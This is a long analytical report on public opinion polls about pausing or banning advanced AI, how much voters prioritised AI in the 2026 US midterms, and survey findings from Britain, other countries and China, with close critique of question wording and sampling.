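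The mention of 1,000 technology leaders is an expert cue, a hint about what knowledgeable people think. Relying on such hints is reasonable, but the answers then partly measure trust in the experts. To weaken the cue, Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and added that others disagreed. The number of signatories cannot explain the whole gap, because it also appeared in one of the three YouGov wordings that gave around 60%. The alarming quotation about risks may have raised support in the large poll, and the two polls' respondents may have differed.

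A counterargument alone also made little difference. Another of YouGov's three wordings included a short statement against the pause, and 60% still supported the pause, with 21% opposed. Rethink Priorities also gave people a middle option, and 20% said they were neutral. Without that option, people who lean slightly towards a pause have to say either that they support it or that they don't know. Opposition was, if anything, slightly higher in Rethink Priorities' poll than in YouGov's, so most of the neutral group would probably otherwise have been unsure or mildly in favour.

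Some respondents also tend to say yes to whatever a survey proposes, which is known as agreement bias. For example, in Bryson Gillette's poll, 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development had the most support in this group. Since more than half supported each approach, some of them must have endorsed two opposite policies.

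The AI Policy Institute's results fit the same pattern. When it asked likely voters to agree or disagree with three statements about keeping AI under human control, 82% to 86% agreed. When it asked whether they supported or opposed individual proposals for government oversight, 59% to 71% supported them. The content of the questions explains part of the difference, since it is hard to object to a "guaranteed off switch". But there is also a gap between questions with similar content. The institute found that 82% agreed that companies should not yet build smarter-than-human AI, while 64% opposed building superhuman AI, at least for now, when Bryson Gillette listed several positions. The surveys were eight months apart and sampled different groups, so agreement bias probably explains some of the 18-point gap, but not necessarily all of it.

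Most pause questions also leave out the possible downsides of a pause. The Fox News question mentioned China, but only as a reason for speed, and voters could choose careful development without accepting that China might get ahead. By contrast, an undated survey by Public First asked whether the United States should prioritise staying at the technological frontier or responsible development, even if this meant that countries like China took the lead. Staying at the frontier got 43% and responsible development 35%.

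Just Capital asked separately about the possible harms of a pause. Of the adults polled, 40% said it would be a major problem if the United States lost technological or military dominance during a pause, and 35% said the same about difficulty getting foreign AI companies to cooperate. Another 30% were worried about job losses at AI companies and infrastructure builders, and 26% about a broader economic downturn. Since 72% supported pausing or slowing, many supporters evidently believed that it could do serious damage. The figures don't show how many of them would change their minds if the damage were certain.

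### What people choose when there is an alternative

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. It described three approaches to the most advanced AI and asked voters to choose between two at a time:

- No regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity.
- Mandatory safety and security standards for companies, including guardrails to stop AI from helping make bioweapons or evading human control.
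- A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Although the institute calls this a ban, it has an end condition, so it is closer to a pause.

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The stated margin of error is 4.2 points. The institute concludes that voters who chose the ban over no regulation were mostly objecting to the lack of rules.

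That is a fair reading, but the survey described the standards option favorably. The option promised guardrails against AI evading human control, and many supporters of a pause want one because they think nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails. A voter who shared that doubt might still have chosen the ban, but the question gave other voters little reason to consider a ban. The survey also left out Sanders's proposal of a pause followed by standards.

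Guardrails reduced opposition to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, less than they reduced opposition to more powerful AI. Given a choice between a local ban and a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. When the data centre came with guardrails, 38% still chose the ban and 47% accepted the data centre. The drop may have been smaller because AI safety rules do not address a data centre's noise, power lines and water use.

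People distinguish between types of ban. In Public First's survey, a ban on all new AI research was one of only three policies that more people considered a bad idea than a good one. The others were a tax on using AI models and more government funding for AI research. A campaign against superintelligence is therefore more likely to win public support than one against AI as a whole.

### Differences by sex, party, age and AI use

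Women are consistently more cautious than men. In Rethink Priorities' poll, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, men made up 66% of those content for companies to keep developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Women's support for a pause does not seem to come from a stronger belief in superintelligence, since they were more sceptical than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

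In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no differences between the parties in support for a pause. More recent polls show a modest gap. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans favoured Sanders's plan, a high figure for Republicans given that Sanders proposed it. The parties were only five points apart on the pace of AI in YouGov's poll at the end of May 2026, but in the AP-NORC poll that September, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans said it was "too fast". By then, President Trump had spoken against slowing down AI, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. But two polls with different methods are weak evidence of a trend.

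Polls disagree on whether older or younger people are more cautious about AI. Baby boomers were the most cautious generation in the Axios Harris poll, with 91% wanting companies to go slowly, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). In 2023, older people were also more likely than younger people to support a pause, and in early 2026 they were more likely to tell Fox News that AI use was moving too fast. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people aged 60 or over.

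Young adults may really have changed their minds. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, the largest rise in any age group. Survey methods may also matter, because careless answers from young members of opt-in panels would pull that group's results towards an even split, which could hide some of its concern. AP-NORC's probability sample should be less affected.

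Just Capital found that 78% of people who used AI every day supported pausing or slowing it, and 49% did so strongly. Support was lower, at about six in ten, among people who rarely or never used it, mainly because more of them were unsure. Other surveys suggest that people who have never used AI are more wary of it. YouGov (2026) reported that in March 2026, 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach among people who had never used AI tools, but it was not in the top three among daily users, 39% of whom supported unrestricted development.

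Agreement bias could explain part of Just Capital's result. Daily AI users in its poll were more likely than other people to favour a pause, but also more likely to call all five possible downsides a major problem and to say that a pause would greatly increase their trust in AI. They may give stronger answers to every question. Even so, using AI does not necessarily remove people's worries about it. In August 2026, 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI, close to the 50% among all adults, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

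Knowing about AI affects people's views differently from using it. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI could already do, and high scorers were more likely to support strict regulation and take the risks seriously. Among them, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But an immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches only for low scorers. High scorers preferred to regulate AI like medicines or software, or to develop it slowly under heavy regulation.

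### Polls by organisations with a stake

Several of these polls come from organisations that would like a particular result. The Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI", and the institute's sister organisation campaigns for AI legislation. The September 2026 poll in Gold's article was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress in New York in which the AI industry spent money against him.

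These sponsors' figures are no higher than those of pollsters without an obvious stake, which suggests that the sponsors did not inflate their results. The Future of Life Institute's figure for an immediate pause is slightly below Verasight's 67%, and the 50% in Bores's poll who thought AI was moving too fast is well below Pew's 63%. In Bores's poll, AI also ranked last among 13 issues that voters cared about, a result that does not help a group that campaigns on AI.

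Sponsors have more influence over which questions people answer and which results reach the press. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute published voters' preferences between a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, and between a ban and standards. Had it left out the second comparison, it could truthfully have announced that 63% of voters wanted a ban. Common Dreams, by contrast, ran a headline that 68% of voters backed Sanders's bill, but those voters were reacting to a short description of a plan. Sanders and Casar did not unveil the bill until two weeks later. Sponsors can also withhold unwelcome polls, and readers can't know how often that happens.

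### Whether people make up their answers on the spot

Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that its questions might be eliciting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people invent because someone asked. This objection is serious because someone who first learns about superintelligence from a survey question cannot have thought much about banning it. The AI Policy Institute found that support for a ban could fall by 42 points when the alternative changed, but this does not prove that people were answering at random. A voter who consistently ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would choose a ban over no regulation and standards over a ban, as the majority did.

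Many of the poll questions about a pause share the same faults. They mention experts or benefits, offer no middle option and leave out the costs, all of which bias the results in the same direction. The usual defence of these polls is that majorities favour caution across firms and wordings, but the shared faults make that agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The questions about pace are better evidence, because they avoid most of these faults and far more people still answer "too fast" than "too slow".

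Blue Rose Research's question had four answers, including "not sure", so about a quarter of people choosing at random would have picked "too slowly". Only 2% of respondents picked it. Even if all of them were choosing at random, no more than about 8% of the sample can have been doing so.

People's views on a pause also fit their other views about AI. In Rethink Priorities' poll, people who expected more harm from AI, worried about it more or thought extinction more likely were more likely to support a pause. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. Purely random answers would not show this pattern. It suggests that people judge whatever proposal a pollster describes by their general feeling about AI.

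This would explain why different proposals get similar results. A six-month pause, a pause until stronger regulations are in place, a pause until safety is proven and a pause combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence each received roughly 64% to 69% support. The six-month pause would have ended in the autumn of 2023, while a pause until safety is proven might never end. The polls are therefore good evidence that most Americans want more caution, but they don't reliably show whether people prefer one of these plans to another.

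Public opinion on AI regulation appears fairly stable. In both spring and summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points over the same four months, so the survey could detect a change in opinion.

A more demanding test is to inform people before asking for their opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has respondents read a briefing and judge arguments from both sides before they decide. In its questionnaire on AI (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), respondents read that some experts fear highly autonomous programs could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and then read the view of other experts. CISSM, a security research centre at the same university, surveyed people about a treaty banning lethal autonomous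 weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, and in the end 74% supported the treaty. A weapons treaty is easier to picture than a pause on AI development, so support for a pause might not hold up as well under the same test.

The Future of Life Institute gave survey respondents a description of superhuman AI and asked them to rate reasons for and against developing it. Among respondents, 67% considered solving major scientific problems a good reason to build it, and 59% said the same about competing with other countries. Even so, 64% thought companies should never build it or should wait until it was safe.

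## How much weight voters give to AI risk

In the November 2026 midterm elections, most Republican voters opposed a new AI data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A voter casts only one vote in each race, based on everything from grocery prices to the president. Their view on AI affects that vote only if they care about AI more than about most other issues and expect the candidates to act differently on it.

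Polls on slowing or regulating AI rarely measure whether the issue would change how people vote. In February 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races. It found that 81% preferred regulatory guardrails on AI to no regulation, but that result does not show whether any of them would switch candidates over the issue.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

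One way to measure priority is to ask people to pick their top two issues from a list. The polling firm Echelon Insights gives voters 16 issues to choose from. In its *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 46% picked the cost of living, 6% picked the environment and climate change, and slightly fewer picked AI. AI did no better the next month, in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). The online magazine The Argument also asked for two top issues, as Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. This method counts only a voter's top two concerns, so AI would score zero even if every voter ranked it third.

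In January 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had risen more over the past year than that of any other issue, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. An issue that starts near the bottom can easily rise the most and still rank low. AI's exact rank also depends on how the list divides issues, because splitting the economy into prices, wages and taxes would push AI down a few places even if people cared about it just as much.

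Open questions avoid that problem. Pew Research Center asked half the respondents to its *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) to name the one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to talk about. Of these, 27% named the economy and another 27% gave no answer. The other half chose from five issues or wrote in their own, and 47% chose the economy. AI was not one of the five, and too few people wrote it in for Pew to list it. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), an open question about the most important political issue produced ten named categories, which included climate, at 1%, but not AI.

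| Poll | Date in 2026 and sample | What people had to name | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | January, online panels | Importance of 39 issues | 29th |
| Napolitan News Service | 17–19 February, 2,000 registered voters | Most important political issue, in their own words | Not listed |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Two top issues | 6% |
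| Echelon Insights | 11–14 June, voters | Two of 16 issues | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | 6–12 July, 1,793 adults | One issue for candidates to discuss, in their own words | 2%, including other technology |
| Echelon Insights, in Puck | 9–13 July, voters | Two of 16 issues | 4% |

### Whether people who expect extinction rank AI higher

The Argument's poll is unusually useful because it asked the same people about extinction and about their priorities. Of the voters polled, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Jain also reports that 25% thought extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

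| Share of all voters | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (2 in 27) ranked it high, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). That belief seems to have made hardly any difference to how people ranked AI.

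However, rounding makes that comparison very unreliable. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the overlap of 2 points could be as small as 1 or as large as 3. If it is 1 point, about 4% of those who expected extinction ranked AI high, compared with 6 to 7.5% of other voters. If it is 3 points, the figures are 11% and 3 to 5%. People who expect extinction could therefore be anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as others to prioritise AI. Jain calls the 25% "exactly one-quarter", and if that is true, the range narrows to between slightly less likely and about twice as likely. The unadjusted gap of two points is also small enough to be due to sampling error.

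Even allowing for rounding, at least 89% of the voters who thought extinction likely put two other issues ahead of AI. Only about a third of those who ranked AI high thought extinction likely, or at most 55% if every rounding error went the same way. Many people who name AI as a top issue must be concerned about something other than extinction, so the 6% figure overstates the share of voters who make existential risk a priority. The best estimate of that share is around 2%.

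### The autumn of 2026 and the midterms

AI was still not a leading issue for voters after AI companies called for a slowdown in September. It came last of 13 issues in a poll that Alex Bores's organisation published that month. In October, the economy was the top issue for voters of both parties (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped Gallup's list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

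On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked afterwards what had driven people's votes. AI came last with 1%, Cygnal's founder Brent Buchanan said at a webinar covered by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The pollsters asked different people different questions, so their results can't show whether AI's priority rose or fell a little between June and November, though they would probably have shown a large rise.

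In exit polls, CBS News found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This need not contradict Cygnal, which was looking for the issue that mattered most, because a voter can call several issues major factors. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) turned the CBS News finding into "a top issue", though CBS News itself added that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Data centres are also a narrower subject than AI, with its own local politics.

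### Data centres, jobs and loss of control

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on the day of the midterms, Mills reported. Candidates in both parties had been backing away from data centre projects since the summer (Axios, *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, 2026). Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had held for years (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

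People angry about data centers complained about electricity bills, land, water and the small number of jobs on offer, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, though Brookings also sees a link to wider fears about AI. Most of this anger had little to do with AI escaping control. Moving a data center to the next county would hardly address the fear that superintelligence could kill everyone.

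Voters also seem to judge the parties differently on AI and on data centres. In September, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats with AI, according to a New York Times/Siena poll covered by Rothschild (2026) in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. In November, Democrats led by 21 points on data centres among voters in battleground contests, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The second poll was for Climate Power, an advocacy group, and the two samples differ, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

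Worry about jobs is probably another reason people answer "AI." Saad (2026) found in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. When Blue Rose Research asked about AI directly in March 2026, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. Only 52% were concerned when the question gave no cause, even though that question also covered losses to AI, so mentioning AI may have added a few points.

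Campaigns also have a reason to talk about jobs. Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 political videos between January 2025 and March 2026, and those that combined AI with economic populism raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Its sample script warns of mass unemployment and promises guaranteed work, healthcare and housing, but does not mention losing control of AI.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Bores's defeat, however, was a success for the industry. Searches found no exit poll that asked about AI escaping human control, and no race that the issue clearly decided.

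Some politicians nevertheless believe voters care a great deal about AI. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, said that AI was "consistently one of the top issues" when he talked to voters at home (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Foster was campaigning for a House committee on AI at the time, and people who seek out their congressman are not a random sample. Those voters may also have been talking about data centres. Senior congressional staff were closer to the polls, with only 6% expecting in April that AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues (Punchbowl News, 2026, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*).

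### Why the gap is so wide

Much of the gap between concern and priority is normal. In its July survey, Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, while 2% named AI or technology as the issue for candidates to discuss. The gap was even wider for healthcare, with 69% very concerned about its cost and 4% naming it. People have many worries, and a question that allows one or two answers leaves most of them out, so a low percentage doesn't show that people don't care about an issue. Jain's headline, that a quarter of voters think extinction is possible and don't care, therefore goes too far.

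Competition from other issues is a less satisfying explanation for people who think extinction likely, since extinction would make those issues irrelevant. Perhaps many of them don't fully believe their own answer. People lose nothing by saying "likely" to a pollster, and some of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants gave high probabilities that they did not seem to believe. Firm believers ought to rank AI much higher than other people do, but on The Argument's central estimate, those who called extinction likely ranked it barely higher. Because the figures are rounded, this is only a hint that many don't fully believe their answer. A better test would be to ask the same people again some months later and see how many still said "likely".

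Others may believe the answer but think of the event as far off. Jain gives no date for the extinction that 27% expected, and a voter who imagines it happening in 200 years can reasonably worry about rent first. Concern about jobs follows a similar pattern in Blue Rose Research's survey, where 79% were concerned about young people finding fewer opportunities because of AI, 23 points more than were concerned about their own family in the coming year. Those two questions differ in who is affected as well as when, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time.

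Jain argues that dangers stay theoretical until people see them in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He cites abortion polls, which did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. The success of the campaigns against data centres supports his argument, because data centres are the part of the AI boom that people can see. AI still ranked low in November, after the hack of Hugging Face in July, but the hack was a weaker test because it hurt nobody and hit a company that few voters would know.

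A sense of powerlessness could also keep people from acting on their fears. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the webinar that voters were angry about a world "spinning faster and less and less in their control", according to Mills. In Blue Rose's polling, 57% felt the world was moving too fast for them to keep up. But people don't need power to name AI as a top issue, so powerlessness explains how they vote better than how they rank issues. Voters did act when the ballot gave them a direct say on local data centres.

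The parties offered voters little choice on AI policy. In Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), 22% of adults agreed more with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% agreed more with the Republicans and 51% agreed with neither. That was the highest "neither" share of the 12 issues, compared with 33% for the budget deficit. Pew offered no "don't know" option, so the 51% probably includes many people who did not know what either party wanted. Such voters might care deeply about AI but have no reason to base their vote on it.

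This explanation implies that AI will matter more in elections if the parties take opposing sides. They may have begun to do so with Trump's opposition to a slowdown. But Sanders and Casar's bill came only six weeks before the election, which left candidates little time to run for or against it.

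## Surveys outside the United States

Pollsters outside the United States have asked mostly about AI in everyday life and seldom about losing control of it. Several large international surveys show how much people have heard about AI and how they feel about it. A few British polls have asked about human extinction and about banning superintelligence, and students at two Chinese universities have answered a question about extinction. Searches found no figures on either subject for most other countries.

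### How much people have heard about AI

Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and surveyed Americans in June. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in the median country, 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. The table shows the share of adults in eight of the countries who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

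| Country | How Pew interviewed people | Heard a lot | Heard nothing | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Phone | 53% | 11% | 28% |
| France | Phone | 52% | 8% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | Phone | 41% | 10% | 39% |
| South Africa | Face to face | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Brazil | Face to face | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| South Korea | Phone | 21% | 21% | 16% |
| India | Face to face | 14% | 35% | 19% |
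| Kenya | Face to face | 12% | 49% | 31% |

People in richer countries had generally heard more. The correlation between a country's GDP per person and the share who had heard a lot was 0.81, so differences in wealth could account for about two-thirds of the variation between countries (0.81² ≈ 0.66). South Korea is an exception. It is far richer than South Africa, but a smaller share of its people had heard a lot. Among South Koreans, 52% of those under 35 had heard a lot, compared with only 6% of those aged 50 and over.

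In every country surveyed, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI. Online surveys are therefore most biased where many people are offline. Pew interviewed people in India and Kenya in person, and an online panel would have missed many of those who had never heard of AI. Online panels in such countries mostly reflect the views of educated city dwellers, so a comparison of online results from India and Britain sets India's better-off minority against nearly the whole British population.

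### Which countries worry most, and about what

Ipsos' annual AI Monitor survey covered 32 countries in 2026. Its report *The British reserve* says 62% of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across all the countries, and only 29% of Britons said such products excited them. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* describes this as a pattern across English-speaking countries. In both 2025 and 2026, people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia were more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere.

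Pew's results only partly fit that pattern. Australians and Canadians were among the most concerned, at 49% and 45%, but so were Italians (50%), Brazilians (48%) and Greeks (47%), all well above the British. A nine-country survey covered in Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* supports Ipsos's results: 46% of Britons and 50% of Americans thought AI already harmed society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Much of that gap may be due to people who had not made up their minds, since between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know whether AI was good or bad.

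Worry tends to be lower where people trust their government to handle AI. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 19% were mainly concerned about AI. In Greece, the figures were 22% and 47%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several international surveys, found that Southeast Asian countries were both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. Within countries, Poushter and colleagues also found that people more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. It isn't clear which attitude leads to the other, or whether some people are simply more positive about everything.

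India's low level of concern is also partly due to missing answers. The three answers in Pew's results for India add up to only 74%, so about a quarter of people did not answer, perhaps because some had never heard of AI. Among those who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 40% in Britain.

Women are warier of AI than men nearly everywhere. Men were more positive in all nine countries covered by Social Europe's article, and Pew found that women in many countries were more likely than men to be mainly concerned. In June 2026, 41% of men and 31% of women in Britain expected AI to benefit them, according to the Office for National Statistics. Older people are also generally warier than younger people, a difference Pew found in 18 of the 25 countries it surveyed.

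The effect of using AI on people's attitudes is less well established. *UK Compass*, a report by the research firms Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 31% of people in Britain who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11% of those who had not. Pew's closest international finding is that the heaviest internet users feel more excitement than concern about AI more often than other people do. People who like a technology are more likely to use it, so neither result shows that using AI makes people less worried.

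All these questions concern AI in general, so a Greek who worries about losing her job and one who worries about human extinction would give Pew the same answer. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (July 2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, emphasised personal worries such as damage to relationships. When asked where AI would do the most good, people in the five countries put preventing pandemics and biological attacks first, which *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* described as surprising. Many of them had probably not heard the argument that AI could help someone create a pandemic.

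### Whether Britons think of AI as a cause of extinction

Almost all British adults are at least aware of AI, according to a 2025/26 survey by the government's technology department, DSIT, but few name it as a likely cause of human extinction. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of adults would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events reached 25%.

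The Existential Risk Observatory had asked Americans almost the same question that April, and 15% named AI. Both surveys used volunteers from Prolific. The six-point difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the methods also differed. Rethink Priorities weighted its results to match the British population, and the two organisations sorted answers by different rules. For example, the observatory counted "computers" as AI, while Rethink Priorities had a separate category for technology in general. When the observatory surveyed Dutch people, 11% named AI.

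More people choose AI when a survey lists it as an option. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of Britons picking "robots/artificial intelligence" as one of up to three likely causes of human extinction rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. The 2023 survey came just after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. AI was the only cause picked by more people than in the previous survey, but the share of Britons who expected a human extinction event in their lifetime hardly changed, at about one in ten. The news seems to have led more people to see AI as a likely cause of extinction without making them think extinction more likely.

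AI's share was nearly twice as high with YouGov's list as with Rethink Priorities' open question, even though most people seem to have picked only two causes from the list and named three in the open question. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the idea plausible only once somebody mentions it, or that they may have already thought of it but feared that writing "robots" would look silly. The surveys were also a year apart, and YouGov asked when the extinction statement was fresh in the news.

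Limiting people to three answers can also create misleading differences between groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto did not raise the issue. They were much less likely than other voters to name climate change, so more of them had an answer left for something else.

In autumn 2023, as Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 50% thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. Both figures had hardly changed since the spring, despite months of news coverage.

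In the Center for Data Innovation's *2024 State of AI UK* (2024), 40% of UK adults said they had not known that leading AI labs aimed to create superintelligence, so at most 60% had known. Only 21% thought that trying to create it was a good idea.

### British support for slowing or banning advanced AI

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has commissioned the British polls closest to the proposals for a pause. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online for it on 16 and 17 January 2025. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which could mean stopping the work or only slowing it down. A clearer result is that 60% supported prohibiting AI smarter than humans. Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 87% would back a law requiring developers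 to prove their systems safe before release. García Martínez, who cites the poll when lobbying politicians for ControlAI, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 79% supported creating a British AI regulator.

Since 87% supported proof of safety and 60% supported the ban, at least 27% of Britons wanted proof but did not support a ban. The two policies could have the same effect in practice. If nobody can prove that a superintelligence is safe, a law requiring proof would keep it off the market, though a company could still build one and use it internally. Respondents probably did not consider this, and many may have been thinking of ordinary product testing.

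An earlier YouGov poll for the group, on 18 and 19 October 2023, found that 60% of British respondents thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). British support seems to have been steady over the fifteen months between the two polls, though the questions may have differed. YouGov's American figure in September 2023 was 63%.

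Other organisations have found equally strong support for caution. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, surveyed 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. According to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% agreed that nobody should introduce AI products before there is proof of their safety, "even if this slows things down". The statement at least mentions the drawback of delay, but it concerns the release of products, so someone could agree with it and still be happy for labs to train ever more powerful models.

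In *UK Compass*, for which YouGov collected the data in December 2025, 65% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 2% thought too slowly, nearly the same as in American polls. When people had to choose between stronger laws and voluntary industry guidelines, 85% chose laws. However, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI.

In April 2026, the polling firm Opinium surveyed the public for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). The college's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reported that a majority backed close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development. Searches found no British poll from 2026 on pausing AI development or banning superintelligence.

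| Survey | Date and UK sample | Proposal or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | 18–19 October 2023, voters | Policy to prevent superintelligent AI | 60% support |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 16–17 January 2025, 2,344 adults | Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60% support |
| YouGov for ControlAI | as above | Halt "quick development" of superintelligence | 73% support |
| YouGov for ControlAI | as above | Proof of safety before release | 87% support |
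| Ada Lovelace Institute | late 2025, 1,928 adults | No rollout until proved safe, even if slower | 89% agree |
| *UK Compass* | December 2025, 2,911 adults | Pace of AI development | 65% too fast, 2% too slow |
| Opinium for King's College London | 16–29 April 2026, general public | Close regulation, even if it slows development | Majority support |

British opinion of AI has become only slightly more negative. The share of adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. That survey and the ONS one both came before news of the July hack of Hugging Face, so neither can show whether it changed people's minds.

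*UK Compass* argues that worry about AI is "reshaping the electoral map", because people who had stopped supporting the governing Labour Party were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. This is weak evidence that AI changed which party people supported. Women were leaving Labour faster than men and are more worried about AI, so those who left could be more worried on average even if nobody left because of AI. The report does not treat AI as the only cause.

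### What is known about China

More than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to figures from Stanford's report cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The article warns that optimism and fear can look alike in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who believes that those who fail to adapt will be left behind may embrace AI out of fear. People can also expect AI to do more good than harm and still see some risk of a catastrophe.

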